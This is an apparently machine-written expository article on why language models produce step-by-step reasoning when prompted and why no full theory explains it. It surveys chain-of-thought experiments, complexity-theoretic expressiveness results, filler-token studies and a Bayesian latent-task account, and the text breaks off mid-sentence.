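# Why language models can produce step-by-step reasoning when told to, and why there is no full theory of it

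## What has to be explained and what researchers say is missing

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. One way to get these steps is to add a sentence like "Let's think step by step" to a question. The model then usually writes out some working before it answers, and it gets arithmetic and logic problems right more often. Researchers have offered several partial explanations, but no accepted theory covers the whole effect.

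A problem from MATH-500, a collection of competition mathematics, illustrates the effect. Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3, and the task is to find the number he should multiply 10 by to get the same result. The correct answer is 3/2. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to a Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In one run, they wrote the beginning of the answer and left the model room for only a few more words. It wrote 10 × 3/2, which gives the result of the division instead of the multiplier. In another run, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step." The model began by restating what Remmy wants to do, wrote 218 tokens in all (a token is a word or a piece of one), and ended with 3/2. The model's parameters were the same in both runs, which differed only in the text it had to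 continue and how much it had room to write.

Given the tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Developers train the model on the same prediction task, adjusting its parameters to minimize the sum of −log p over the tokens that actually came next in a very large body of text. The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. Under this rule, an instruction to reason step by step may change the most probable next token from one that begins an answer to one that begins the working. A theory has to explain how training on ordinary text, and any later training, produced probabilities that change in this way.

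Later training differs from model to model. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Instruction tuning trains a base model further on requests paired with good responses. A reasoning model has also gone through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward successful outputs, and it writes long chains of thought, usually without being asked. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) lists OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude among the models that reason explicitly. Users can use the prompt, the text they supply, to get a model to write out steps in two main ways. In few-shot chain-of-thought prompting, they put solved problems, with their steps, before the new problem. In zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, they tell the model to reason step by step but give no examples. An answer without written steps is called a direct answer.

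### From worked examples to a single sentence

Worked examples made the technique famous. Around 2020, researchers usually showed a model a few questions with bare answers and then asked it a new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) kept the example questions but added the steps to their answers. In one illustration, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model said 27 apples were left when the example before the question had a bare answer. When the same example included its steps, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

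Eight such examples, written by hand, more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The gain appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote chains that were "fluent but illogical" and did worse than when they gave only an answer. Wei and colleagues also read a sample of a large model's chains in 2022. Of 50 that ended in a correct answer, 48 were logically and mathematically sound, and two reached the right answer by coincidence. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, apart from a calculation slip or a missing step, and the rest contained serious errors of understanding or coherence.

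Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt. They put each question after the letter Q and "Let's think step by step" after the letter A, then let the model continue by greedy decoding. They fed the full text back to the model with an ending such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and took the number that followed as its answer. Their main model was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The added sentence raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of word problems that take several operations, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, gained about as much.

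| Prompt | text-davinci-002, MultiArith | text-davinci-002, GSM8K | PaLM 540B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, direct answer | 17.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 33.8% | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Step-by-step instruction, no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Eight worked examples | 93.0% | 48.7% | 56.9% |

Worked examples remained the better method, but a single sentence gave most of their benefit, even though it contained no information about arithmetic. It also helped on quite different tasks, raising accuracy from 0.2% to 57.6% at joining the last letters of four words, and from 12.8% to 91.4% at tracking a coin through four possible flips. The size of the coin gain depends on the phrase used to introduce the direct answer, because with a plain "The answer is" the baseline was already 53.8%. On MultiArith and GSM8K, the same change of phrase moved the baseline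 by five points or less, so the main results stand. The instruction did not improve accuracy on common-sense questions, and on one set of them, CommonsenseQA, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

In this experiment, the sentence opened the model's answer, so the model had to continue an answer that already introduced steps rather than respond to a request for them. In a chat system, the same words normally appear in the user's message, and the model has to respond to them as a request. An explanation that works for one arrangement may not work for the other, and much of the later disagreement depends on this difference. Reynolds and McDonell had already tried a similar sentence, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), on a simple arithmetic problem and without measuring the effect across tasks.

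### What has changed since

In 2022, language models mostly gave an answer without reasoning steps unless something in the prompt led them to include them. Many current models reason step by step by default. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes chains of thought elicited by a prompt, which are brittle and depend on its wording, from those trained into a model by reinforcement learning, which appear regardless of the prompt's style. Ariel and colleagues report that by late 2026 the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accepted requests with reasoning switched off.

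Their own experiments show that the habit extends well beyond reasoning models. They tested 29 instruction-tuned models with any built-in reasoning mode turned off. When asked for only the final answer to a GSM8K problem, the models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time. They still did so a third of the time when the prompt forbade any working "under any circumstances", and every time when it didn't mention working. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, since some long answers just restated the question, but a judging model found at least one real reasoning step in 63% of the long GSM8K answers. For example, when told to give only the final answer to the Remmy problem, the model wrote 84 tokens, including working, and got it right.

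This makes the effect of the instruction harder to see. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode off. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised its score by 2.7 percentage points compared with asking for only the answer, and by 16.0 points compared with answers that the researchers had begun for it and cut short. The first gain was smaller because the model was already writing steps when asked for only the answer, so the small gain does not show that steps hardly matter to a strong model. A theory has to explain why an instruction starts the steps, and also why models so often write them without one, even when told not to.

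The size requirement has weakened as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model size needed for chain of thought keeps shrinking as developers finetune models for it. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, found that a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, well under a hundredth of the old threshold, scored 7.9% on GSM8K with direct answers and 59.7% with chain of thought. This suggests that training accounts for much of the change, but the evidence is not conclusive because today's models differ from those of 2022 in many ways besides their tuning data.

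### Why the steps begin, why they are sound, why they help

The question of why chain of thought works covers three things that need separate explanations: the model writes steps when it could have answered immediately, the steps are mostly sensible, and the answer that follows them is better than the one it would have given without them.

A multiplication problem shows how one of these can have a good explanation while the others have none. In *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) imagine a model trained on products of single digits, multiplication by ten, and addition, but not on products of a one-digit and a two-digit number. The model has not learned an answer to 7 · 26. But if a rule breaks the problem into 7 · 2 = 14, then 10 · 14 = 140, then 7 · 6 = 42, then 140 + 42 = 182, the model has learned how to do each step, so it can reach an answer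 that it could not have produced directly. This is a clear and convincing explanation of why steps help, and the paper expresses it mathematically. The expected error is at most the error on the last sub-question when all the earlier ones went right, plus the error that comes from having followed a wrong path to get there.

However, the rule that breaks up the problem is given in advance. Zhang and colleagues define it as a fixed sequence of functions, each of which takes the original question and everything answered so far and returns the next question. The theory does not explain why steps begin, that is, why a model that has just read "7 · 26" and an instruction writes "7 · 2" instead of a three-digit number. It also does not explain why the model produces this decomposition instead of a useless one, such as 7 · 2 followed by 7 + 6. It addresses this question of soundness only in part,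 through an analysis of how far an early mistake can spread.

Telling a model to reason step by step does not always make it start reasoning, produce steps that make sense, or improve its answer. Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 sometimes just rephrased the question. The small models that Wei and colleagues tested did start reasoning, but their fluent chains were nonsense. Sensible reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. One CommonsenseQA item asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the choices include a child's room and a house. The expected answer is the child's room, which text-davinci-002 chose when it answered directly. After "Let's think step by step", it reasoned that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room, that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and that the toy car is therefore likely to be in a house. The researchers marked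 the reasoning as correct, but the answer was scored as wrong.

An explanation of one of these facts can therefore be right without explaining the others. Most existing theory is about the benefit of step-by-step reasoning.

### The gap in the researchers' own words

In 2023, the strongest theoretical result concerned expressive power. For a class of arithmetic problems, a model of fixed depth can reach the answer if it writes steps, while a model that must answer directly would need to grow very quickly with the length of the problem. Tutunov, Grosnit and colleagues argue in *Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* (2023) that such work "leaves unanswered how LLMs can be triggered to produce CoTs". They try to answer that question, but only for prompts with worked examples because, they say, the instruction alone performs less well. In its informal version, their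 bound on the distance between the model's chains of thought and correct ones is ρᴺ, where N is the number of examples and ρ is less than one. With no examples the bound equals one, which is uninformative because any two probabilities differ by at most one.

A year later, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of open research problems, included a section whose title states that a qualitative understanding of reasoning capabilities "is lacking". Question 44 in the catalogue is how language models acquire the ability to do reasoning tasks from their training. Other researchers had credited training on written reasoning, training on computer code, and instruction tuning, but how much each contributes was not known. Anwar and colleagues also left open whether training on written reasoning improves reasoning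 in general or only supplies better rules of thumb. This gap concerns the soundness of the reasoning, and it is more basic than the one Tutunov and colleagues identified, because even a complete account of how an instruction triggers reasoning would have to explain where the reasoning came from.

Surveys and papers from early 2026 do not report that either gap has closed. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what happens inside models during multi-step reasoning and says that "we still lack a unified mechanistic theory". It organizes the field around seven research questions, including how models learn in training to reason in multiple steps without writing them out, when and why chain of thought helps, and whether it accurately records the computation. None of the seven asks why an instruction makes a model start writing steps, which fairly reflects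 where research effort has gone. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Apple, calls the forces behind the success of chain of thought "largely unclear", even though its benefits have been studied more than its trigger. The internal signal that triggers step-by-step reasoning "remains poorly understood", according to He and colleagues, who identify internal features that can set off such reasoning. Those features would show what the trigger looks like inside a trained model, but not why training put it there.

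Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, come closer than most to claiming a general answer. They call it "a profound theoretical mystery" that a few worked examples help models solve problems that examples with only answers do not. They object that earlier theories offer guarantees only in limited cases, rest on assumptions that may not fit real models, and never compare one way of prompting with another. Their own framework compares a bare prompt, examples with only answers, and worked examples. It too leaves out the step-by-step instruction without examples, which is the case that made the effect so surprising.

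Later in 2026, the theory became more exact but remained narrow in scope. In May, Zhang and colleagues still wrote that "relatively little is known theoretically" about language models under this kind of prompting. In June, Takanami (2026) presented "a unified theoretical account" in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*. The account covers only how the length of a chain affects error in linear regression, the fitting of a linear rule to data.

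A November paper from the same line of work makes it easy to see what such a theory covers. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, consider a simplified model that receives L example points, collected in a matrix X with targets y, together with a current guess s at the weights of the linear rule. The "chain of thought" that teaches it consists of K steps of gradient descent, the standard method of improving a guess little by little:

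sₖ₊₁ = sₖ − (η/L) X(Xᵀsₖ − y), starting from s₀ = 0,

where η sets the size of the step. Training teaches the model to produce each guess from the one before. At test time it applies what it has learned again and again, beyond the K steps it saw. Let α be the number of example points per dimension of the problem and τ the number of training tasks per dimension. The amount of training on steps is then φ = τ(K − 1). In the limit of very large problems, the model recovers gradient descent exactly if φ is greater than both 1 and 1/α, and can go on reasoning correctly past the length of its lessons. Otherwise its error may stay bounded, or grow with every further step, quadratically in one regime and exponentially in another. With few example points, more training on steps can even make long chains worse before it makes them better.

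This is a substantial result about when learned steps remain sound, and the same qualitative behavior appeared in somewhat more realistic architectures. But the model can only take another step. It reads no words, receives no instruction, and cannot answer at once, so it cannot be used to study why steps begin. Neither of these two papers, nor the May paper by Zhang and colleagues, claims to have closed the gap that Tutunov and colleagues described in 2023.

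### What a full theory would have to do

A full theory would have to start from the causes, which are the training text and the training objective, and derive the effect of the instruction from them. It should show why a model that has minimized its prediction error on that text, and then gone through further training, responds to a question and the instruction by giving more probability to continuations that begin with reasoning steps than to those that begin with an answer. It should also show why those steps are likely to be good. An account that assumes from the start that the model has a rule for breaking up problems, or that it can do nothing except take steps, leaves this unexplained.

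Researchers disagree about how much a theory may assume about the training data. Jiao and colleagues criticize an earlier theory, by Hu and colleagues, for assuming that the data already contain multi-step solutions of the right form, because this may hide how reasoning could arise from ordinary text. The criticism has some merit, since a model's ability to write worked solutions needs little explaining if its training data are full of them. But real training data do include textbooks and worked homework, so a theory that left them out would not describe real models. It is reasonable to require that assumptions about the data be checkable, though at present outsiders often can't check them. Kojima and colleagues listed the lack of public information about training data as a limitation of their study.

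A full theory would also have to explain why models reason step by step when the prompt contains an instruction to do so but no worked examples. Worked examples show the model what a solution looks like, how long it should be and where the answer goes, and a theory can treat each further example as evidence about what the user wants. The instruction alone is one short sentence, so whatever else the model needs to write a sensible solution to the problem must come from its training. The theory also can't treat the instruction as necessary, because many models now write steps without being asked.

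A theory should also predict failures before anyone measures them. It should explain why a model sometimes rephrases the question and stops there, and why it sometimes reaches the right number but keeps reasoning until it has changed it to a wrong one, as Kojima and colleagues noticed on MultiArith. It should predict which tasks gain nothing, and how the effect varies with wording and model size. Two findings of Ariel and colleagues would make good tests because they concern whether a model starts writing steps, separately from whether the steps help. Models asked for a bare answer on GSM8K were more likely to write at length when the question was hard, with the odds rising by a factor of 1.11 for every ten points of difficulty. Giving the models five examples with bare answers cut the share of long replies from 43.7% to 4.0%, while explicitly telling them not to show their working still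 left it at a third.

The theory needed here would explain whether a model starts to write out its working, whether that working is mostly sound and whether the answer improves, averaged over many questions of a kind. This is less demanding than an exact theory, which would give the model's next word for any prompt. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell argued that an exact theory of prompting would be about as hard to formulate as the Hamiltonian of observable reality, the function from which physicists derive how a system changes over time. They reasoned that a system which predicts human text must in effect model human behavior and the physical world, since both shape what people write. They may well be right about an exact theory, but average regularities can have an explanation even when nobody could write one down for an individual reply.

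## Explanations from what written steps make possible

The most developed theory of chain of thought starts from a limit on how much a language model can compute before it writes its first word. Writing steps lifts that limit and makes many tasks easier to learn. This is the strongest case for explaining the steps by how they help the model answer, and much of it rests on mathematical proof.

### Five cups and a fixed number of layers

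Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and revises all the lists together in a fixed series of layers. In each layer, a component called attention lets a token's list take in information from the lists of earlier tokens. The last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. A model with 50 layers therefore does 50 rounds of work, each depending on the one before. A longer question adds work within each round, but the number of rounds stays the same.

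Suppose five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5. A model that records the order after each swap writes B A C D E, then B E C D A, then C E B D A, then C E B A D. Each line depends only on the previous line and one swap, so the thousandth line is no harder than the first. Each written line becomes part of the model's input, and the model can use all its layers again for the next swap. A model that gives the final order without writing the intermediate ones has to handle every swap in a single pass through its layers.

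Two consecutive swaps amount to one rearrangement of the cups, and two such rearrangements amount to another. By repeatedly combining pairs, a machine with enough parallel parts can reduce 1,000 swaps to one rearrangement in 10 rounds, and a million in 20. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while the model's number of layers does not. Most complexity theorists think that no method of reasonable size works in a fixed number of rounds for lists of every length. Five is the smallest number of cups for which they think so.

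In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a problem of this kind, with arbitrary rearrangements of five items instead of swaps. The models solved it when they wrote out steps, but without steps they mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options.

Written steps also give a model more to learn from, which alone might explain the gain. Li and colleagues tested this by training some models to predict the partial results at each position of the input, without letting them write those results down and read them back. These models always did worse than the ones that wrote steps on problems that seem to need serial work. Addition modulo 7 is easy for parallel machines, and shallow models could do it on reasonably long inputs without writing anything. These results fit the theory well,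 because writing helped a lot where the theory predicts a need for serial work.

### What the theorems establish

Complexity theorists group problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them, often using circuits of simple gates as the model. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve. The number of gates in these circuits may grow only as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³, and some gates output the majority of their inputs. In NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the number of layers may grow with the logarithm of n. The cup problem is among the hardest in NC¹, in the sense that if it belonged to TC⁰, everything in NC¹ would too. Researchers widely believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, but nobody has proved it. P contains every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

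Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied these ideas to evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime, so that every number is a single token, and assumed that the model stores numbers to about log n bits of precision. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can answer all such problems directly. But a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can solve arithmetic expressions of any length if it writes one operation at a time, turning (2 + 3) × 4 − 6 into 5 × 4 − 6, then 20 − 6, then 14. Four layers are enough to solve the equations step by step.

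They also trained real models on these two tasks and two others. Three-layer transformers that learned from worked solutions were almost perfect at every difficulty level, while models that learned only from answers mostly scored below 60%, even with more layers. On arithmetic, the models that wrote steps still scored above 95% when 30% of their training data had a missing step and a corrupted token.

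How much a transformer gains from writing steps depends on how many it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes t tokens on an input of length n, using roughly t² + n² steps. If t is polynomial in n, transformers can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

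| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Adding numbers modulo 7 |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory (about log n) | No problem known where these steps help |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and possibly more | The five cups |
| About n² | Some problems on networks too | Whether one point in a network leads to another |
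| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P | Whether a set of linear equations has a solution |

The positive results assume an idealized form of attention and small changes to the standard architecture. Li and colleagues obtained a similar result for models that, like real ones, store numbers with a fixed number of bits. With T written steps, such a model can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can, because each token records the output of one gate. Their construction allows different parameters for each input length, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every length. The 2026 survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* found that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰, and that transformers with no limit on steps can imitate any Turing machine.

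These theorems are better evidence for what steps make possible than for why GPT-3 did better on grade-school word problems. The impossibility results mean that no transformer of fixed depth is right on every input of every length. As the computer scientist Daniel Hsu pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, a model might still handle special cases. A GSM8K problem takes only a handful of operations, and the pairing shortcut would let a model with a few dozen layers track more cup swaps than a user is likely to type. If such a model fails on a short problem, the cause is more likely the methods it learned than a lack of layers. Depth still matters in practice. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which models needed a minimum number of layers to combine several facts without writing anything.

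Models can also get past the depth limit without writing. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. These transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that written steps allow, in the same number of rounds. The need for serial computation therefore explains why more rounds help a model, but not why those rounds should be written as readable sentences.

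### Steps that make a task easier to learn

The second part of the case is that written steps make solutions easier to find in training. A model that could represent a solution might still never find it. In *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, Yang, Li and Wipf (2025) studied a learner that receives examples with their intermediate results. For each step, it learns a separate rule that maps the result before it to the result after it, and then it chains the rules together. They proved that, for a fixed number of steps, the number of examples needed depends on the hardest step, not on the complexity of the whole task.

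Their clearest example is sparse parity, where the input is a string of zeros and ones and the answer depends on whether the number of ones at a few hidden positions is odd or even. The learner they analyze fits simple rules to a fixed set of features. It can't learn this task from questions and answers alone, however many it sees, but it can when given suitable intermediate results. A different kind of learner might succeed without the steps, but tests on existing language models agreed with the main result. Accuracy rose as the hardest step became easier, however difficult the whole task was.

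In this theory, the model learns within the prompt from worked examples that already show how to divide up the problem, but an instruction to think step by step doesn't show this. The division also has to be a good one, since a first step that only copies the question leaves all the difficulty in the second.

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, studied whether training can teach a transformer to use written steps. They used the linear regression setting that Takanami and Pehlevan later took up, with each written step an improved guess at the weights. Without written steps, a one-layer transformer can improve its guess only once, which leaves a large error when examples are few. Writing steps lets it improve the guess many times and come close to the true weights. Huang and colleagues also proved that gradient-based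 training on correct steps reaches this solution, whereas the expressiveness theorems show only that suitable parameters exist.

Several analyses from 2026 examine how much a learner gains from seeing the steps during training instead of only the answers. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that when the steps are given, the number of training examples needed has a bound that doesn't depend on the length of the chain, while with only the answers, the number must in many cases grow with that length. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) treats a learner that meets problems one after another. If it sees only the right answers, its total number of mistakes can grow with the length of the chains, and the paper identifies conditions under which seeing the steps removes that growth.

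There is a ceiling on this advantage. Let m(ε) be the number of examples needed to bring the error down to ε, and let M be the number of tokens in the chain, each a zero or a one. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that

m_answers(ε) ≤ (40M/ε) · (1 + m_steps(ε/24)).

So learning from answers alone never needs more than a limited multiple of the data needed to learn from written steps. But the method behind the proof is unusable in practice. It generates every possible combination of chains for a set of questions, trains a predictor on each combination, and uses new questions with known answers to find a good predictor. For 50 questions with chains of 20 tokens, that means about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The bound therefore suggests that written steps help more by sparing the learner an impossible search than by reducing the data it needs.

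All of these results assume that someone supplies the steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) makes this point about the most general of the earlier theorems, which show that next-token prediction can efficiently learn any yes-or-no function that a computer can efficiently compute. The learner in those theorems trains on perfect chains of thought. Real training text contains some good worked solutions, but also many bare answers and much bad reasoning.

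### When steps cost accuracy

The model can also make a mistake at any written step, and later steps build on that mistake. Zhang and colleagues analyzed how far such mistakes spread and found that the added error can stay bounded, grow linearly with the number of steps, or grow exponentially. As a simplification, suppose every step adds an error of 0.01 and multiplies the error it inherits by r. After 20 steps, the total is about 0.02 if r is 0.5, exactly 0.2 if r is 1, and more than 60 if r is 1.5. The cups are close to the linear case. If the model once writes two cups in each other's place, those two stay exchanged to the end, but the mistake doesn't displace any others.

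Zhang and colleagues also proved that the damage can be arbitrarily large if a small change in a question can greatly change the answer or the next question. This can happen even to a model that is always close to the right answer on single questions and would answer the last one perfectly if all the earlier steps were right.

Training on longer chains can make up for having fewer training tasks, as in Takanami and Pehlevan's model, but requiring answers too early can do harm. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) studied a looped model that decides whether a path connects two points in a network. Information can travel at most one link per round. When the researchers trained the model by scoring its answer after every round instead of only at the end, it was right 65–70% of the time on 12-link paths after one round. It couldn't yet have followed those paths, so it must have been relying on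 superficial cues, and it later failed on longer paths however many rounds it had. The rounds were internal, and the model was trained to give early answers, not correct intermediate results, so the finding doesn't count against worked solutions. It does show that a training signal at every step doesn't by itself teach a model to reason.

### Dots in place of steps

If steps help because they give the model more computation, their wording might not matter, and a row of dots could do as well. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* with a task called 3SUM. Each problem lists groups of digits, and the model has to say whether any three groups add up to zero in every place, ignoring carries. For 05, 75, 22 and 13, the answer is yes, because the digits of 75, 22 and 13 add up to 10 in both places, which leaves 0 when the carry is dropped.

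A small four-layer transformer scored 66%, close to guessing, on lists of 12 inputs when it had to answer immediately. With dots between the question and the answer, it scored 100%. The model can use each dot's position to add up one pair of inputs, then check all the pairs against the remaining inputs in parallel.

But the model needed special training to use the dots. Half of its training examples had dots, and the other half had written chains that listed the sums of pairs, with no sum depending on another. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, it did no better than a model without them. Models also almost never learned to use the dots when the written chains were more like human reasoning, where what to compute next depends on what came before.

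Dots can't replace written steps on every problem. When the model writes out a line of cups, that result becomes input to its first layer, but a dot contains no result to pass back. Each dot allows more computation in parallel without adding rounds, so even with polynomially many dots a transformer stays within TC⁰. If the usual conjecture holds, dots would not let a fixed model follow ever longer lists of cup swaps.

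Wei and colleagues found no benefit from dots in 2022, and Pfau and colleagues cite later tests in which the commercial models GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing. More recent models do gain from filler. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that meaningless text, such as a count from one upward, raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, with no written reasoning. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger effects in two open Chinese models. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's score from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The prompts included five examples with filler, but neither model had special training to use it.

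Brauer and colleagues then found that they could read intermediate values of the calculation from the models' internal numbers at the filler positions. When they replaced those numbers with ones from a similar problem, the other problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. With filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered at once, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Large models can thus get some benefit from extra computation alone, but that computation is arranged differently from a written solution.

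### Why a benefit does not explain the habit

Text-davinci-002 answers roughly 10% of GSM8K questions correctly when it answers directly and 41% when it writes steps. Training to predict text doesn't reward a model for this improvement, because the text already exists and the model doesn't choose what to write.

Say that 70% of the texts with such a question continue with a bare answer and 30% with working. If the model gives probability q to the bare answer, its average loss at this point is

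−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q = 0.7. The model's accuracy doesn't appear in this expression. Even if steps made every answer correct, the best prediction would still be a bare answer 70% of the time.

Training does reward some preparation for later tokens, however. When a later prediction is wrong, the correction also changes how the model processes the earlier tokens that the prediction drew on, and Pfau and colleagues cite evidence that models compute things early for later use. This may be how large models came to benefit from filler without special training. But it affects only the internal numbers at each token, because the token itself is fixed by the training text.

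Two training methods from 2025 show what rewarding a useful step would involve. In *RLP* (2025), the model writes a short thought before predicting the next token of ordinary text, and the reward is the resulting gain in the log-probability of the true token:

reward = log p(next token | text, thought) − log p(next token | text).

The second term comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that is not given the thought. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses a simpler rule: the model reasons, predicts a token, and receives a reward only if the prediction is right. Ordinary next-token training has no term of either kind.

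The experiments behind the theory leave the same gap. Feng and colleagues trained some models only on worked solutions and others only on answers, so they didn't test which of the two a model would produce if it had learned both. They state that their work doesn't explain how particular prompts trigger the steps. The filler results raise another problem, because if models wrote whatever text improved their answers, a model that does better with dots should sometimes write dots on its own. Brauer and colleagues got Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, to produce its own filler in 71% of attempts, but only by showing it examples and telling it not to reason in words.

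The best reply is that reinforcement learning does reward steps for their benefit. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. With the figures above, steps appear in 30% of attempts but in about 64% of the successful ones, so training pushes the model toward writing them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* argues that the growth of chains during such training is a learning phenomenon as well as a way to get more computation. The benefit of steps can therefore help explain why reasoning models write them.

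But reinforcement learning can only reward attempts the model makes. If the model never wrote out its steps, there would be no successful chains to reinforce, so earlier training must have made it write them at least some of the time. Kojima and colleagues also found the effect of "Let's think step by step" in 2022, before reasoning models existed. The first chains, and the model's response to that sentence, have to come from the text it learned to predict or from the requests and responses used to tune it.

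## The view that an instruction tells the model which kind of text to continue

An arithmetic question in a book may come from an answer key, where a number follows it, or from a chapter of worked solutions, where several lines of working follow it. A model predicts text better if it can distinguish the two. On this view, "Let's think step by step" is a clue because it is more common in written-out reasoning than in answer keys. A model that has learned these frequencies gives more probability to steps after the phrase. This requires training to reward accurate prediction, but not correct answers.

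Xie, Liang and colleagues first turned this idea into a theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without the parameter changes that traditional supervised learning uses to fit examples. According to the theory, to predict the later sentences of a long, coherent document, a model has to infer from the earlier ones what sort of document it is. When a prompt contains several solved examples, the model can use the same skill to infer the task they share.

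Let x be the prompt, y a continuation, and θ the latent task, meaning the unobserved kind of text or task that the prompt belongs to. Then

p(y | x) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) · p(θ | x), where p(θ | x) is proportional to p(x | θ) · p(θ).

The prior p(θ) is how common each latent task is in the training text, and p(x | θ) is the probability of this prompt in text of that kind. Their product is proportional to the posterior p(θ | x), the probability of each latent task given the prompt. The formula follows from the rules of probability for any text produced by first choosing a task and then choosing words that suit it. A model that predicts such text perfectly must make the same predictions as the formula, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to θ.

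Xie and colleagues tested the theory by training models on a small artificial dataset. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, learned from examples in the prompt. This suggests that the ability depends more on the structure of the training text than on the transformer's design.

### From answer keys to worked solutions

The following figures are invented. Suppose that after a certain arithmetic question, 90% of the training text continues with a bare answer and 10% with a worked solution. The phrase "let's think step by step" comes next with probability 0.0001 in answer keys and 0.02 in worked solutions. The posterior for a worked solution is then

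(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.0001) = 0.002 / 0.00209 ≈ 0.96.

The phrase is rare even in worked solutions, but it is 200 times rarer in answer keys. Its appearance therefore multiplies the odds of a worked solution by 200, from 9 to 1 against to about 22 to 1 in favor.

Suppose the model is right 15% of the time when it gives a bare answer and 60% of the time when it writes out a solution. If it samples its reply from its probabilities, its expected accuracy without the phrase is 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 20%. With the phrase, it is about 58%. Greedy decoding, which Kojima and colleagues used, can make the change more abrupt. If greedy decoding always followed the more likely kind of text, accuracy would jump from 15% to 60%. But it compares single tokens, and a worked solution can begin with many different words, so the switch may come before or after the point where the two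 kinds of text are equally likely.

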